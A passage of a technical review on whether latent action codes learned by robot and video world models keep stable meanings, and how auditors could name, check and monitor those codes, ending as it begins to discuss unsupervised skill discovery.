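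Lachapelle presents his analysis as an explanation of why finite lists of codes work well in practice. He notes, however, that his proof does not cover the standard method of rounding to the nearest codebook entry. The proof requires the inverse model's probabilities to vary continuously with the frames, and rounding jumps from one code to the next. He conjectures that rounding can therefore produce codes that change meaning within a connected set of scenes.

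### Why several demonstrators can settle what one cannot

The theorem assumes that chance plays no part in what follows an action. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The video looks the same whether the set is faulty or somebody out of view is using the remote control.

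His proof that one anonymous stream of video is not enough gives two explanations for the same data. In the television example, suppose the channel changes in half of the recorded minutes. Perhaps the viewer presses the button in half of the minutes and the remote always works. Or perhaps the viewer presses it in half of the minutes, the remote works three times out of four, and the set changes channel by itself in a quarter of the minutes without a press. The second explanation also predicts a change in half of the minutes, since ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½. More footage cannot distinguish the two explanations, but they differ on how reliably pressing the button does what the viewer intends, which is the kind of fact a supervisor needs.

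Schur shows that labels saying who is acting can resolve this, even though nobody records the actions. Each demonstrator e has a policy π_e, and all of them share one environment. The distribution of next frames for one demonstrator is then a weighted mixture of the effects of the actions:

p(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ p(o′ | o, a) π_e(a | o)

The effects p(o′ | o, a) are the same for every viewer, and only the weights differ. If a viewer can influence the television only through the remote, any difference between viewers in how often the channel changes must come from their choices.

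Many sets of effects and weights can still fit the mixtures exactly. Schur picks the set whose effects differ least from one another, measured by the volume they span, and proves that it is the true one when the demonstrators are diverse enough. In the television example, if one viewer's channel changes in 75 per cent of minutes and another's in 25 per cent, the method infers that the remote works three times in four, that the channel changes by itself one minute in four, and that the first viewer always presses while the second never does. This is right only if one viewer really does always press and the other never does. If instead the remote always works and the viewers press it in 75 and 25 per cent of minutes, the method is wrong about both the remote and the viewers. Schur's condition implies that in every scene, for every action, at least one demonstrator never takes it.

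The result applies to each scene separately, so the numbering of the actions could differ from one scene to the next. If the effects vary continuously and the scenes are connected, a single numbering applies everywhere, for much the same reason as in Lachapelle's proof, and a few labelled actions then show which action each number stands for. If the scenes fall into separate pieces, each piece can have its own numbering and needs its own labels. No method can distinguish two actions in a scene where they have the same effect.

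Ordinary video collections do not fit these conditions well. People film themselves in their own kitchens, so two demonstrators rarely appear in the same scene. The demonstrator's identity must affect the next frame only through the choice of action, which fails if demonstrators have arms of different lengths or robots with motors of different speeds. The number of actions must be known in advance, and there must be at least as many demonstrators as actions. Footage of several operators taking turns steering one robot at one bench would fit better, and a laboratory could easily record who was at the controls. Schur proposes a training objective based on the proof but reports no experiments with it, so it is unknown whether it would work on real footage.

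### Coordinates that change with the scene

The arguments so far concern lists of codes. Many recent models use continuous codes, which have more room to change meaning. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Olaf-World*, give a proof that takes three lines. Take any trained inverse model I and forward model F. For each context c, such as a particular room or camera position, choose any reversible scrambling G_c of the code space. Then define

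I′(x, x′) = G_c(I(x, x′))

F′(x, z) = F(x, G_c⁻¹(z))

The new inverse model scrambles each code and the new forward model unscrambles it before use, so the predictions and the loss don't change. The forward model can do this because it can identify the context from the frame it receives. The vector (1, 0) may mean "forward" in one room, while (0, 1) means "forward" in another. If someone infers a code in context A and uses it in context B, the result is the motion for G_B⁻¹(G_A(z)), where z is the original code and G_A and G_B are the scramblings in the two contexts. This is the intended motion only when the two scramblings agree.

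The proof for discrete codes relies on the list of codes being finite. One numbering of a finite list cannot change gradually into another, so continuity keeps the numbering the same across connected scenes. A continuous code space can rotate slightly with each small change of scene and end up pointing the opposite way in a distant scene without any jump. A common penalty, which pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution with independent noise in each coordinate, removes most rotations. According to Jiang and colleagues, it still allows coordinate swaps and sign changes, which can differ from context to context. A sign change could be enough to exchange left and right.

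The proof shows that the loss permits this, but training may not produce it, since one network handles all the scenes and reusing a single set of coordinates may be easier to learn. To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues used game-engine footage filmed either through the character's eyes or from behind, with eight recorded actions, four for moving and four for turning the camera. They trained a linear probe to recognise the action from the code in one view and tested it, unchanged, in the other. The scores are macro-F1, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, weights the eight actions equally, and has a maximum of 1.

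| Probe trained on → tested on | AdaWorld (usual loss) | Olaf-World (aligned codes) |
|---|---|---|
| First person → first person | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| First person → third person | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Third person → third person | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Third person → first person | 0.50 | 0.59 |

AdaWorld, an earlier model trained with the usual loss, lost some accuracy when probes were transferred between views in one direction and none in the other, though its third-person accuracy was already low. The proof allows a larger loss. If the two views had used unrelated coordinates, the transferred probes would have scored near chance, about 0.12 for eight equally common actions. But when Jiang and colleagues compared the average code for each action across the two views, AdaWorld's codes for different actions looked similar, so the meaning shared across views only weakly distinguished one action from another.

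The proposed remedy ties the codes to features from a separate video network, trained earlier on other footage and then frozen. This network turns each frame into a feature vector, and a new loss term rewards the average code over a clip for pointing in the same direction as the average change in those features. Similar changes in the world then push the codes in similar directions in any room. Accuracy rose in every column of the test results, but the gap between views also grew. Probes on the aligned codes lost about a quarter of their score when tested on the other view.

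The remedy has two limits for a supervisor. The average change in features over a clip is the last frame's features minus the first frame's, divided by the number of steps, so the frames in between have no effect. A hand that reaches out, touches something and returns within the clip therefore has almost no overall direction to align with. The shared meaning also depends on which frozen network is used. In a shorter training run, the score from first to third person was 0.47 with one video network, 0.30 with another, and 0.18 with an image network that had not been trained on motion.

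### Two training runs of the same tokenizer

Training the same model twice is the most direct test of whether the objective determines the codes. In *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions*, Jadhav (2026) trained Moto's tokenizer, which turns pairs of frames into codes, from two random starting points with the same objective. Each version then encoded the same 1,280 clips of a simulated robot arm at eight tokens per clip, producing 10,240 tokens.

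To compare the two sets he used the adjusted Rand index. Take every possible pair of tokens and ask whether each model puts the two in the same group, meaning that it gives them the same number. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the models agree. With Moto's 128 possible numbers, that share is close to 98 per cent even for unrelated groupings, because most pairs are in different groups in both. The adjusted version subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest:

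ARI = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score 0 on average. The index depends only on which tokens share a number, so groupings that differ only in their numbering still score 1.

The two runs scored 0.001. When Jadhav paired the two models' token numbers one-to-one to maximise agreement, the models agreed on 4.1 per cent of tokens, against 3.9 per cent for a random pairing. Both models still predicted frames well, with mean squared errors of 0.008 and 0.011. A supervisor who had worked out what each token did in the first model would have learned almost nothing about individual tokens in the second.

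He also ran the released Moto tokenizer at 16-bit precision instead of 32-bit, without otherwise changing the model, and it gave most tokens a different number. Models are usually trained at 32 bits, but developers often run them at 16 because it is faster.

| What changed between the two evaluations | Tokens that received a different code |
|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers to a 16-bit format (bf16) | 74% |
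| 32-bit numbers to a faster mode on Nvidia chips (TF32) | 21% |
| Nvidia A30 chip to Nvidia A100 chip (his own tokenizers) | 2.5–8% |
| 32-bit to bf16, with an untrained tokenizer | 2% |

Because the model rounds each output to the nearest codebook entry, an error in the third significant digit can change which entry it picks when two are almost equally close. The untrained tokenizer's tokens barely changed, so Jadhav concludes that training places many inputs near boundaries between entries. If tokens changed independently, a rate of 2.5 per cent per token would alter at least one of the eight tokens in 18 per cent of transitions, and a rate of 8 per cent would do so in 49 per cent.

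The different codes may not have changed the robot's behaviour much, because two neighbouring codebook entries can stand for nearly the same motion. Jadhav ran a small check on this, with 256 pairs of frames and a single instruction to push a block to the left. Running Moto's released policy at 16 bits changed 74 per cent of the codes it predicted and moved its arm commands by 60 per cent of their average size. Random codes moved the commands by 133 per cent. So the codes do influence Moto's arm, which was uncertain from the way Chen and colleagues trained it, and the shift caused by precision was large. The 16-bit format also alters the arithmetic of the action decoder, however, so some of the 60 per cent may not come from the codes.

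These results come from one author and one model, and the two runs he compared were not matched. He stopped one at 150,000 training steps and used the other at 99,000. The second run also moved between types of chip partway through, which introduced small numerical breaks. Neither difference seems likely to have reduced a high score to 0.001, but a matched comparison has not yet been done.

A more important caveat is that the index compares single tokens, while all eight together describe the motion. For example, one office might file its letters by day of the month, month and year, and another by weekday, week number and year. Two letters that share a weekday are no more likely than chance to share a day of the month, so comparing those two entries would give a score of about zero, even though each full label identifies the same day. The two versions of Moto may likewise have split the same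 information about motion differently among their eight tokens. Jadhav acknowledges that his measurement can't exclude this. He did not run a direct test, which would train a translator from one model's complete codes to the other's and measure how well it predicts them.

He used the freedom to choose the grouping deliberately. Using published recordings from the premotor cortex of a monkey drawing shapes, he added a loss term that rewards the tokenizer for representing two shapes as similar if the monkey's neural activity was similar while drawing them. On shapes left out of training, the correlation between the tokenizer's pattern of similarity and the neural one was 0.52, compared with 0.20 to 0.26 without the term. A simple description of each stroke's starting direction did better, at 0.65, so the brain data may have added little beyond that. The term also raised the tokenizer's frame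 prediction error by 76 per cent, and on robot video the tokenizer used only 44 of its 128 codes, compared with 126 without the term. The experiment shows that a designer can push the codes towards a chosen structure, but with one run per target, it does not show that two runs would then agree.

### Evidence that codes are stable inside one model

Other researchers have found that codes carry over from one video to another when the model stays the same. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained on a very large collection of internet video and tested what they call cycle consistency. They infer codes from video A and use them to predict a video that starts from a frame of an unrelated video B. They then infer codes from that predicted video and use these to predict video A. If the motion was preserved, the final prediction should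 be nearly as good as one made with the original codes.

The error rose by a factor of 1.03 to 1.34, depending on the model and the dataset. The smallest rises came from codes rounded to a codebook, but this is little evidence that those codes are better, because they carried so little information that the model predicted hardly better with them than without any. A model that ignored its codes entirely would show no rise at all. The continuous codes with the most capacity had larger rises, but the model still predicted better with them after the round trip than with the rounded ones.

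A more basic limit is that cycle consistency only tests whether the inverse and forward models are consistent with each other in each scene, so a code that reverses its meaning between scenes can still pass. Suppose code 1 means left in video A and right in video B. The inverse model infers code 1 from a man walking left in A. The forward model applies code 1 in B, which moves a ball to the right. The inverse model infers code 1 again from this movement, because code 1 means right in B. The forward model then applies code 1 in A, which moves the man left, and the final prediction is perfect.

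Looking at the predicted video for B is a better test, since a reversed code would show up as movement in the wrong direction. Garrido and colleagues show an example in which codes from a man moving left make a flying ball stop and move left too. In another, codes from a walking man are applied to a scene with two people, and only the person nearest his position in the picture starts to walk. The researchers conclude that the codes describe movement at a place in the image, relative to the camera, because the camera is the only thing all internet videos have in common.

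A code of that kind, such as "whatever is at the left of the picture moves left", can keep its meaning across thousands of videos. But the object it moves depends on where the camera points, so the same code could move a cup in one session and a person's arm in the next. When Garrido and colleagues trained a small network to convert robot commands into codes without showing it the scene, it settled on codes that produced no movement. This is probably because the same command corresponds to different codes from different camera positions, and the average of several directions is close to standing still. The network worked once it also received earlier frames.

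*LAPT-Scale* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether codes keep their meaning across scenes by swapping them between videos. Its model learns continuous codes of 32 numbers from 23,300 hours of first-person video. The test keeps the starting frame of a target video, replaces its code with one from a donor video, and compares the prediction with the donor's own motion and with the target's original prediction. In all three pairs shown, the hands in the target scene take on the donor's direction of movement while the room stays the same. This suggests the codes kept their meaning, since a code that meant something else in the target scene would have produced a different motion. But three examples judged by eye are not enough to establish how often this works.

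Their probe test covers many more clips. A single linear classifier, trained on frozen codes, identified the person's action in first-person video with an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.23 for a comparable model with a rounded codebook. One classifier can only work across many scenes if similar actions have similar codes in all of them, so this is reasonable evidence that meaning is shared within the model. The result also adds to a conflict between theory and practice, because the proofs favour finite lists, which can't change their numbering gradually, but the continuous codes carried far more information about the action on varied human video.

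### How both findings can hold

Garrido et al. and Xiang et al. test whether similar motions have similar codes within one set of weights, at one precision, and find that they largely do. Jadhav tests whether two sets of weights, or two ways of doing the arithmetic, assign the same numbers, and finds that they largely don't. These findings are compatible because a model can consistently place "move left slowly" next to "move left quickly" and still arrange its codes in a way that no other training run repeats. Similar codes for similar motions are enough for the forward model to predict well, and the loss rewards nothing further.

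Rounding accounts for part of the difference. A small numerical error shifts a continuous code slightly, and the motion it stands for hardly changes. The same error can push a rounded code over a boundary and give it an unrelated number, even when both numbers stand for almost the same motion. Rules that name a region of the code space should therefore keep working after a change of precision more often than rules that name a token. Neither kind would keep working after retraining, since a new run can rotate a continuous space just as it can renumber tokens. Jadhav's seed comparison covers only a rounded model, and none of the experiments above repeats it for continuous codes.

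### What an audit has to hold fixed

A dictionary of codes, or a list of forbidden ones, applies only to the weights the auditor examined. Retraining the tokenizer makes it worthless, and fine-tuning the policy and decoder together requires checking it again.

The number format also has to match. An auditor who examines a model at 32 bits on a server, while the robot runs it at 16 bits to save time, may be studying codes that the robot mostly doesn't use. The simplest precaution is to audit in the deployed format with the same chip settings. Differences between chips are smaller but still matter for a rule that names individual tokens. A developer who can't keep every robot on one type of chip can run a fixed set of clips on each machine and compare the codes with the auditor's. Where they differ, the developer can feed both versions to the action decoder to see whether the difference changes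 the motor commands.

A machine can pass a check on one kind of image and still fail on the images the robot will encounter. Jadhav's similarity scores for pictures of drawn strokes were identical to the last digit on four types of chip, but codes for robot video differed between two of those types.

The developer controls the weights, precision and hardware, and can confirm them with a checksum or a line in a configuration file, but does not fully control the visual domain. Under the proofs, a code can still change its meaning between scenes that no chain of training footage connects. In the game-engine test, even codes trained for consistency lost a quarter of their score when the camera switched from a first-person view to one behind the character. Auditors can list the rooms, cameras and viewpoints they covered, and a developer can bolt the camera in place, but someone will eventually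 move the table or open the blinds, so an audit of codes has to be combined with checks while the robot is running.

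## Giving the codes names a person can check

After an auditor has fixed the weights, the number format and the cameras, the codes still need names. A name is a claim about behaviour, such as "code 12 closes the gripper", and it helps a supervisor only if a test could prove it false. A single movement to the right would disprove "code 12 moves the hand 2 to 5 centimetres to the left", but almost no test would disprove "code 12 moves the arm".

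Researchers have several ways of finding names for the codes, though they devised them mostly to show that the codes resemble actions, which is easier to show. These methods all deal with motions that last from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, so behaviours that last many steps need other methods.

### Plots, pictures and counts

The most common method is to plot the codes and colour each one by the true action. Schmidt and Jiang did this for all 16 of their games using UMAP, an algorithm that reduces a long vector to two coordinates while trying to keep neighbours together. Each dot in their plots is one transition in the video. In seven games, including Maze and Miner, the dots formed well-defined clusters that matched the player's button presses. In five others, including CoinRun and Ninja, the dots for each button broke up into fragments. Those five mostly show only the part of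 the level around the character, so each step brings new scenery into view. Schmidt and Jiang think the code has to describe that scenery too.

The colours come from recorded actions, which existed only because a trained agent had played the games. The plots also show the vectors before rounding, which are not quite the codes that the forward model received. For a supervisor, the bigger problem is that a plot hides exceptions. A cluster of 10,000 dots with 50 in the wrong colour looks pure, but the code does something else once in every 200 uses.

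*CLAW* includes a similar plot for continuous codes in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Several actions, such as the movement directions, fall in distinguishable regions, with some overlap. Because a recorded command can differ from its visible effect, the plot alone can't show whether a stray dot is a bad code or a good code with a misleading label.

A second method needs no recorded actions. The auditor gives the forward model a frame and a code, then describes what changed in the predicted picture. Schmidt and Jiang did this for the clusters in Miner. For *ViPRA*, a robot model pretrained on codes, Routray, Pan and colleagues (2025) took codes from a clip of upward motion and applied them to the first frame of a clip of downward motion. The predicted video showed upward motion.

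Such pictures show what a code does only if the forward model relies on the code. One check measures, in decibels, how much better the model predicts with the right codes than with random ones. In the *CLAW* experiments on Crafter, the difference was 8.3 decibels for CLAW, 9.1 for LAPO and only 0.15 for AdaWorld. AdaWorld's predictions there were nearly as good with a random code as with the right one, so names based on pictures of its codes would mostly describe what usually happens next in the game.

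The same experiments score whether a picture of a code's effect in one scene is a good guide to its effect in another. The researchers group transitions that have the same recorded action, apply each code in the other transitions' scenes, and measure how much worse the predictions become. A score of 0 means no worse, and a code that simply stored its own next frame would score 1. On Ninja, CoMo, an earlier continuous model, scored 0.86, even though its forward model relied heavily on the codes (7.3 decibels). CLAW scored 0.17 on Ninja but 0.51 on another game, Climber. Naming CoMo's codes from one picture each would have produced convincing names that were often wrong in other scenes.

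*CLAW* also acknowledges that its model learns what transitions look like but not which ones are possible, so it can generate futures that could never happen. When its researchers moved codes from one robot scene to another, the gripper followed its original path, but the objects moved differently because they had started in different places. A name taken from these pictures should therefore describe the hand ("moves right") and leave out the result ("pushes the cup").

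Continuous codes can't be listed and named one by one, but an auditor can name a region of them by example. *CLAW* does this by picking a transition and retrieving the three others whose codes are closest to it. In the examples shown, the neighbours share the gripper's motion while the objects vary. The system uses a similar look-up to act, matching each code its policy predicts to the nearest code in a small set of videos with recorded actions and executing the action recorded there. A supervisor could look at the clip the robot is about to copy, which makes the clip a very direct name for the code. However, the approach loses precision. It harvested wood in 86 per cent of Crafter games, but opened a drawer with a simulated arm in only 13.5 per cent of attempts.

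Routray and colleagues use a codebook of only eight entries and describe each transition with several tokens. For each position in the token sequence, they also compared how often each entry appeared in clips of upward versus downward, left versus right, and vertical versus horizontal motion. The frequency of some entries, such as 0, 2 and 5, varied systematically with the motion. The pattern also depended on the position, so an entry needs a separate name for each position it can occupy.

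A code can appear more often with one motion than with another and still be a poor name for that motion. Suppose entry 5 appears in the third position in 30 per cent of upward clips and 20 per cent of downward ones, and the two kinds are equally common. An observer who sees it there and guesses "up" will be right only 60 per cent of the time.

*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026), a single-author company preprint, shows that statistically significant differences can be of little practical use. Liu rounded the outputs of V-JEPA 2, a video network, to eight symbols without changing the network, and compared the symbols across contrasting kinds of action. The symbols describe video content rather than the change between two frames, so they are only a rough parallel to latent action codes. Every difference was significant at p < 0.0001, but a symbol carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information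 about the kind of action. Liu reports this as 1.2 to 3.9 per cent of the 3 bits that one of eight symbols can carry, which somewhat understates the result because telling two equally common groups apart takes only 1 bit. Even so, an observer would get the same amount of information from a test that is right 61 to 70 per cent of the time, where guessing is right half the time. Many symbols read together could do better.

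The counts for *ViPRA* are also limited because the finished robot doesn't compute codes when it acts. Its network receives recent images, the instruction and a noisy draft of the motor commands, which it refines in ten steps. Even a perfect dictionary of ViPRA's codes would therefore describe only its training, and a supervisor would have no codes to read while the arm moves.

### What a probe can establish

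Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used a probe to predict a label in words instead of a motor command. Their model reads an image and an instruction and produces a continuous code. In training, that code has to predict both the features of the next frame and the new positions of 256 points tracked in the picture. They then trained label predictors on different inputs from a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks:

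| What the label predictor received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First frame | 0.310 |
| First frame, repeated ten times | 0.326 |
| First frame and nine LAPA codes | 0.641 |
| First frame and nine CoMo codes | 0.712 |
| First frame and the nine frames that followed | 0.804 |
| First frame and nine CARE codes | 0.842 |

The first two rows are a useful control because they show that the scene alone is not enough to identify the label. The codes clearly carry information about it. Oddly, CARE's codes do better than the real frames, even though the frames contain everything visible that the codes could describe.

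One possible explanation is that CARE's network receives the instruction as input. Shi and colleagues do not define their labels, but the suite has ten tasks, each with its own instruction. If the label is the task, the codes could encode it from the instruction alone, regardless of how the arm moved. LAPA and CoMo would then be at a disadvantage, because they normally infer their codes only from frames. A simple test would be to give the network the wrong instruction and check whether the predicted label matches the instruction or the motion. Until someone runs that test, the 0.842 is weak evidence that the codes name movements.

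Each label applies to a run of nine codes together with a starting picture, not to any single code. A trained network predicted the labels and got about one run in six wrong, so this error rate doesn't measure how well a person would do.

Shi and colleagues also report what they call linear probing, although their probe is a small neural network. Its error in predicting the true action was lower for CARE than for CoMo on three of four task suites (0.647 against 0.839 on the suite used for the labels) and slightly higher on the fourth. A neural network can extract information even when it is thoroughly mixed up in the code. A linear probe is a stricter test, but the experiments with distractors showed that even a linear probe can succeed on a code that is full of background information.

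Neither kind of probe shows that the policy or the decoder uses the information the probe finds. The code-swapping test checks this by altering the code until the probe's answer changes from "left" to "right" and seeing whether the command changes too. In CARE, fine-tuning for robot control also adjusts the network that produces the codes, so names given before fine-tuning would need checking again.

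### Tests with people

Genie, the playable world generated from video, is the best-known case of people using learned codes directly. Its designers limited the codebook to eight entries so that a person could play with them. The entries have no labels, so a player learns them by trying each one and watching what happens, as with the buttons on an unfamiliar controller. In the published examples, the same code produces the same kind of movement from different starting images, but these examples don't measure how quickly or reliably players learn the eight codes.

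In work published in 2020 and later extended, Dylan Losey and colleagues ran controlled tests in which people steered a seven-joint assistive robot arm with a two-axis joystick. Their encoder compresses each recorded arm command into two numbers, and their decoder turns those numbers and the arm's current state back into a command. In use, the joystick supplies the two numbers. They trained the system on demonstrations with recorded commands, so the tests are evidence about whether people can use compressed actions, not about codes learned from unlabelled video.

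They set three criteria for codes that people can use:

- Controllability: some sequence of codes takes the arm from any state to any other state that the task needs.
- Consistency: the same code has similar effects in similar states.
- Scaling: a larger code produces a larger motion.

Participants completed eating and cooking tasks more efficiently with the learned codes than with the usual method, in which the joystick switches between modes, or with existing systems that share control between person and robot. They also reported that the tasks felt easier. The later work added studies with non-disabled participants and a test with two disabled adults who use assistive devices daily. Its system also had to learn a personal mapping from joystick directions to codes, because people expect different things when they push the stick to the left.

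These results are encouraging, but they don't transfer easily to supervision. Consistency is judged only between similar states, so a code's meaning may drift from one end of the table to the other. Losey and colleagues wanted some drift so that the same push of the stick could carry a cup in one place and tip it in another. A person at the joystick watches the arm and corrects unexpected movements, but a supervisor who has to approve a code before the arm moves gets no such feedback. The relevant experiment would show people the current image and a code's name, ask them to predict what the arm will do, and compare their predictions with what it does. Neither Genie nor the joystick studies measured this.

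### A finite list or a continuous space

Rounding gives a person a finite list of codes to check, and in the games it also reduced duplication among them. When Schmidt and Jiang removed it, some actions had more than one cluster. In the game BigFish each action had four, so an auditor would have had to name four clusters per action instead of one.

Those games have a short list of buttons, however, while robot arms move continuously. Liang, Czempin and colleagues (2025), in *CLAM*, argue that rounding severely limits what codes can express in fine manipulation. Shi and colleagues add that a robot policy inherits the rounding errors and has no means of correcting them. Liang and colleagues tested the choice on four simulated robot-arm tasks, and also varied whether the action decoder learned after the codes or together with them, so that a few labelled actions could shape the codes. These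 are the average success rates:

| | Decoder trained afterwards | Decoder trained together with the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded codes | 16% | 15% |
| Continuous codes | 23% | 74% |

Continuous codes alone gained seven percentage points, which is modest given the variation between runs. The large gain required both continuous codes and joint training. The experiment therefore shows that continuous codes benefit far more from labels, but not that continuous codes learned purely from video are much better.

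In *ViPRA*, Routray and colleagues replayed LAPA's policy on an arm and found sudden spikes in its commands. On the real robot, such jumps set off the emergency brake. LAPA's final output divides the range of each joint into 255 bins, and near a boundary a slight change in the image can move a joint into another bin. This problem comes from binning real commands, so it has no direct bearing on whether the latent codes should be discrete.

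There is also evidence that a small codebook need not make a robot clumsy. ViPRA, whose codebook has eight entries, had the best average success rate in its own comparison on a simulated benchmark, but it uses codes only in pretraining, so the codebook does not limit the precision of its commands. UniVLA outputs rounded codes when it acts. In a table by Routray and colleagues, it completed 92 per cent of trials on a set of long simulated tasks, against 79 per cent for ViPRA, but only 43 per cent on the first benchmark, against 63 per cent for ViPRA.

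Rounding probably degrades the motion most when the decoder receives only the code, because the code then has to carry every detail. A decoder that also receives the image can supply the missing detail, which makes a short list of codes workable, but the name of each code then describes less of what the arm does.

Continuous codes can also be checked, at least in one design, even though they can't be listed. Liang and colleagues keep the camera image out of their decoder, so each code produces the same command in every scene. An auditor can run the decoder on any code and read the command in real units. This translates the code completely, but it is then unclear why anyone would monitor the code instead of the command.

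### How many checks a dictionary needs

Suppose an auditor has named a code and wants to know how often the name is wrong. The auditor draws scenes at random, applies the code in each, and records whether the motion fits the name. If the name is wrong in a share p of scenes, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest error rate that the result leaves plausible:

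(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With n = 300, p is 0.0099. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 checks can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the name is wrong in fewer than about 1 per cent of scenes. If one check fails, the auditor needs about 475 checks in total to make the same claim.

The total depends on how many names there are. Chen and colleagues' tokenizer, with 128 entries and eight tokens per transition, gives these figures, with Genie for comparison:

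| What gets a name | Number of names | Checks at 300 each |
|---|---|---|
| Each of Genie's 8 codes | 8 | 2,400 |
| Each of 128 entries, whatever its position | 128 | 38,400 |
| Each of 128 entries in each of 8 positions | 1,024 | 307,200 |
| Every combination of 8 tokens | 2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ |

At a minute each, 38,400 checks would take one person 640 hours, or 16 working weeks, which a company that sells robots could afford. Checking every combination would take about 685 years, even at a billion checks a second.

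The 38,400 checks also show less than they seem to. A single token can be named on its own only if its effect stays the same whatever the other seven tokens are, so the auditor has to vary those as well. If the tokens interact, only combinations of them will have reliable meanings. The 95 per cent confidence applies to each code separately, so if all 128 names were wrong in 1 per cent of scenes, about six would still pass. Being 95 per cent sure about all 128 at once takes 781 checks per code, or about 100,000 in total. Even a 1 per cent error rate matters in use, because a robot that chooses two codes a second could make up to 72 wrongly named movements an hour.

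The auditor could instead let the robot work normally, pick 300 moments at random, and check whether the name of the chosen code fits what the arm does. No failures would mean that the names are wrong less than about 1 per cent of the time in ordinary use. This takes the same effort for eight codes, 2⁵⁶ combinations or a continuous space, so this kind of audit doesn't need a finite list. A finite list does let the auditor check codes that the robot rarely uses. A code that appears once in 10,000 steps has only a 3 per cent chance of turning up among the 300, and the rare codes may include the ones a supervisor most wants to know about.

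All of these figures assume that the checks are independent and come from scenes like those where the robot will work. Three hundred frames from one recording are closer to one check than to 300. A computer can quickly decode thousands of codes and compare the resulting commands with the names. It is harder to get varied scenes and someone to judge effects that can't be determined from the command.

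### Starting from the words

All these methods look for names for codes that a model has already learned. *LAP*, by Zha, Hancock and colleagues, instead trains a robot policy to predict its actions as English phrases, such as "move left 5 cm" or "tilt forward 30 degrees". A fixed template produces the phrases from recorded motion of the robot's hand. Each phrase has a verb, a direction, a whole number and a unit, so a person can check it by measuring how the hand moved.

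Zha and colleagues compared their model, which learned from phrases, with one that had the same architecture and training data but learned from abstract action tokens. On three robots that were absent from training, the model trained on phrases succeeded in just over half of its trials, roughly twice the rate of the strongest alternative. The researchers suggest that ordinary language keeps the training signal close to what the underlying vision-language model has already learned. Readable actions may therefore improve performance, which would give developers a reason to adopt them besides oversight.

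But the method needs recorded robot actions, which latent codes were meant to make unnecessary. Zha and colleagues think phrases would tolerate rough labels, such as hand positions estimated from internet video, but have yet to test this at scale. In one part of their training, they show the model two images and train it to describe in a phrase how the robot moved between them. This makes it an inverse dynamics model that outputs English, which is close to a latent action model with named codes. Adding this training raised success on both robots they tried.

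The finished robot does not produce the phrases, because writing out words is slow. When it acts, only a second, smaller network runs, generating motor commands 25 times a second. In Zha and colleagues' comparison, earlier systems that write actions as text when they act generate them about 4, 0.5 and 0.2 times a second. A developer could run LAP's language part alongside the motor network, but Zha and colleagues train each part without access to the other's output. The phrases would therefore be a parallel prediction of what the arm should do, and the arm could do something else.

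The template is a better option because it is a fixed rule with nothing learned in it. A developer can use it at full speed to turn the commands that the motor network has just produced into a phrase. The phrase describes the actual command, without the errors that a probe or a dictionary could introduce. However, it gives only the net movement over a short run of actions, rounded to whole centimetres, and does not mention force. "Move forward 5 cm" is also equally accurate whether the space in front of the hand is empty or holds a glass, so the supervisor has to read it together with the camera image.

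## Skills and options discovered without labels

Putting a cup on a shelf can take a robot arm a hundred commands or more, and a supervisor would rather approve "put the cup on the shelf" than a long run of short codes. Some agents discover behaviours of that length by acting in a simulator or on a real machine instead of watching video. They have no task or demonstration, and a training rule rewards them for behaving differently under different labels. The agent sends real commands to its own body from the start, so nobody has to infer its actions from video.

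### The three parts of an option

A skill is a behaviour lasting many steps that one learned variable selects. An option is a skill that also has rules for starting and stopping. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave the standard definition in 1999, in which an option ω has three parts:

- a start rule I_ω, the set of states in which the option may begin
- a policy π_ω(a | s), which chooses commands while the option runs
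- a stop rule β_ω(s), the probability that the option ends on reaching state s

An option for leaving a room might start anywhere in the room, drive towards the door and stop in the corridor. A higher-level policy chooses an option, which controls the machine until its stop rule ends it, and the policy then chooses again. The stop rule is useful for oversight because a supervisor could check the result before the next option begins.

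Most methods that discover skills without rewards leave out rules for when a skill can start and when it stops. They draw a skill variable z at random when an episode starts and keep it until the episode ends. A controller that later uses the skills usually picks a new one at fixed intervals.

### Rewarding skills that an observer can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, the method that most later work builds on or argues with. Its policy π(a | s, z) chooses a command from the current state and the skill variable. The central quantity in its objective is the mutual information between states S and skills Z:

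I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about which skill is running before seeing the state, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty after seeing it. The difference is large when the agent uses many skills equally often and the observer can identify the current skill from the state.

DIAYN keeps H(Z) at its maximum by drawing every skill with equal probability, so training has to reduce H(Z|S). A second network, the discriminator q(z | s), guesses the skill from the state, and at each step the agent receives the reward

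r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With eight equally likely skills, the agent earns 3 bits when the discriminator is certain and right, and nothing when it can only guess. DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while staying recognisable. Random movement close to another skill's states would confuse the discriminator, so this should push the skills apart.

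A simulated two-legged body called HalfCheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, to do flips, and to fall over. The reward did not favour running or penalise falling, and a fall that the discriminator recognises receives as much reward as a run.

Eysenbach and colleagues compare skills by states rather than commands, because an outside observer can't see a command that changes nothing. Their example is the force of a grip on a cup that does not move. Codes learned from video also miss such commands, even though here the force is recorded.

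### A twitch that scores higher than a useful action

Suppose an agent has two skills and, for simplicity, the discriminator receives only the final state of each episode. Skill 1 leaves the robot's wrist at 10 degrees, skill 2 leaves it at 11, and the arm does nothing else. The discriminator can always identify the skill from the wrist angle, so H(Z|S) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two skills.

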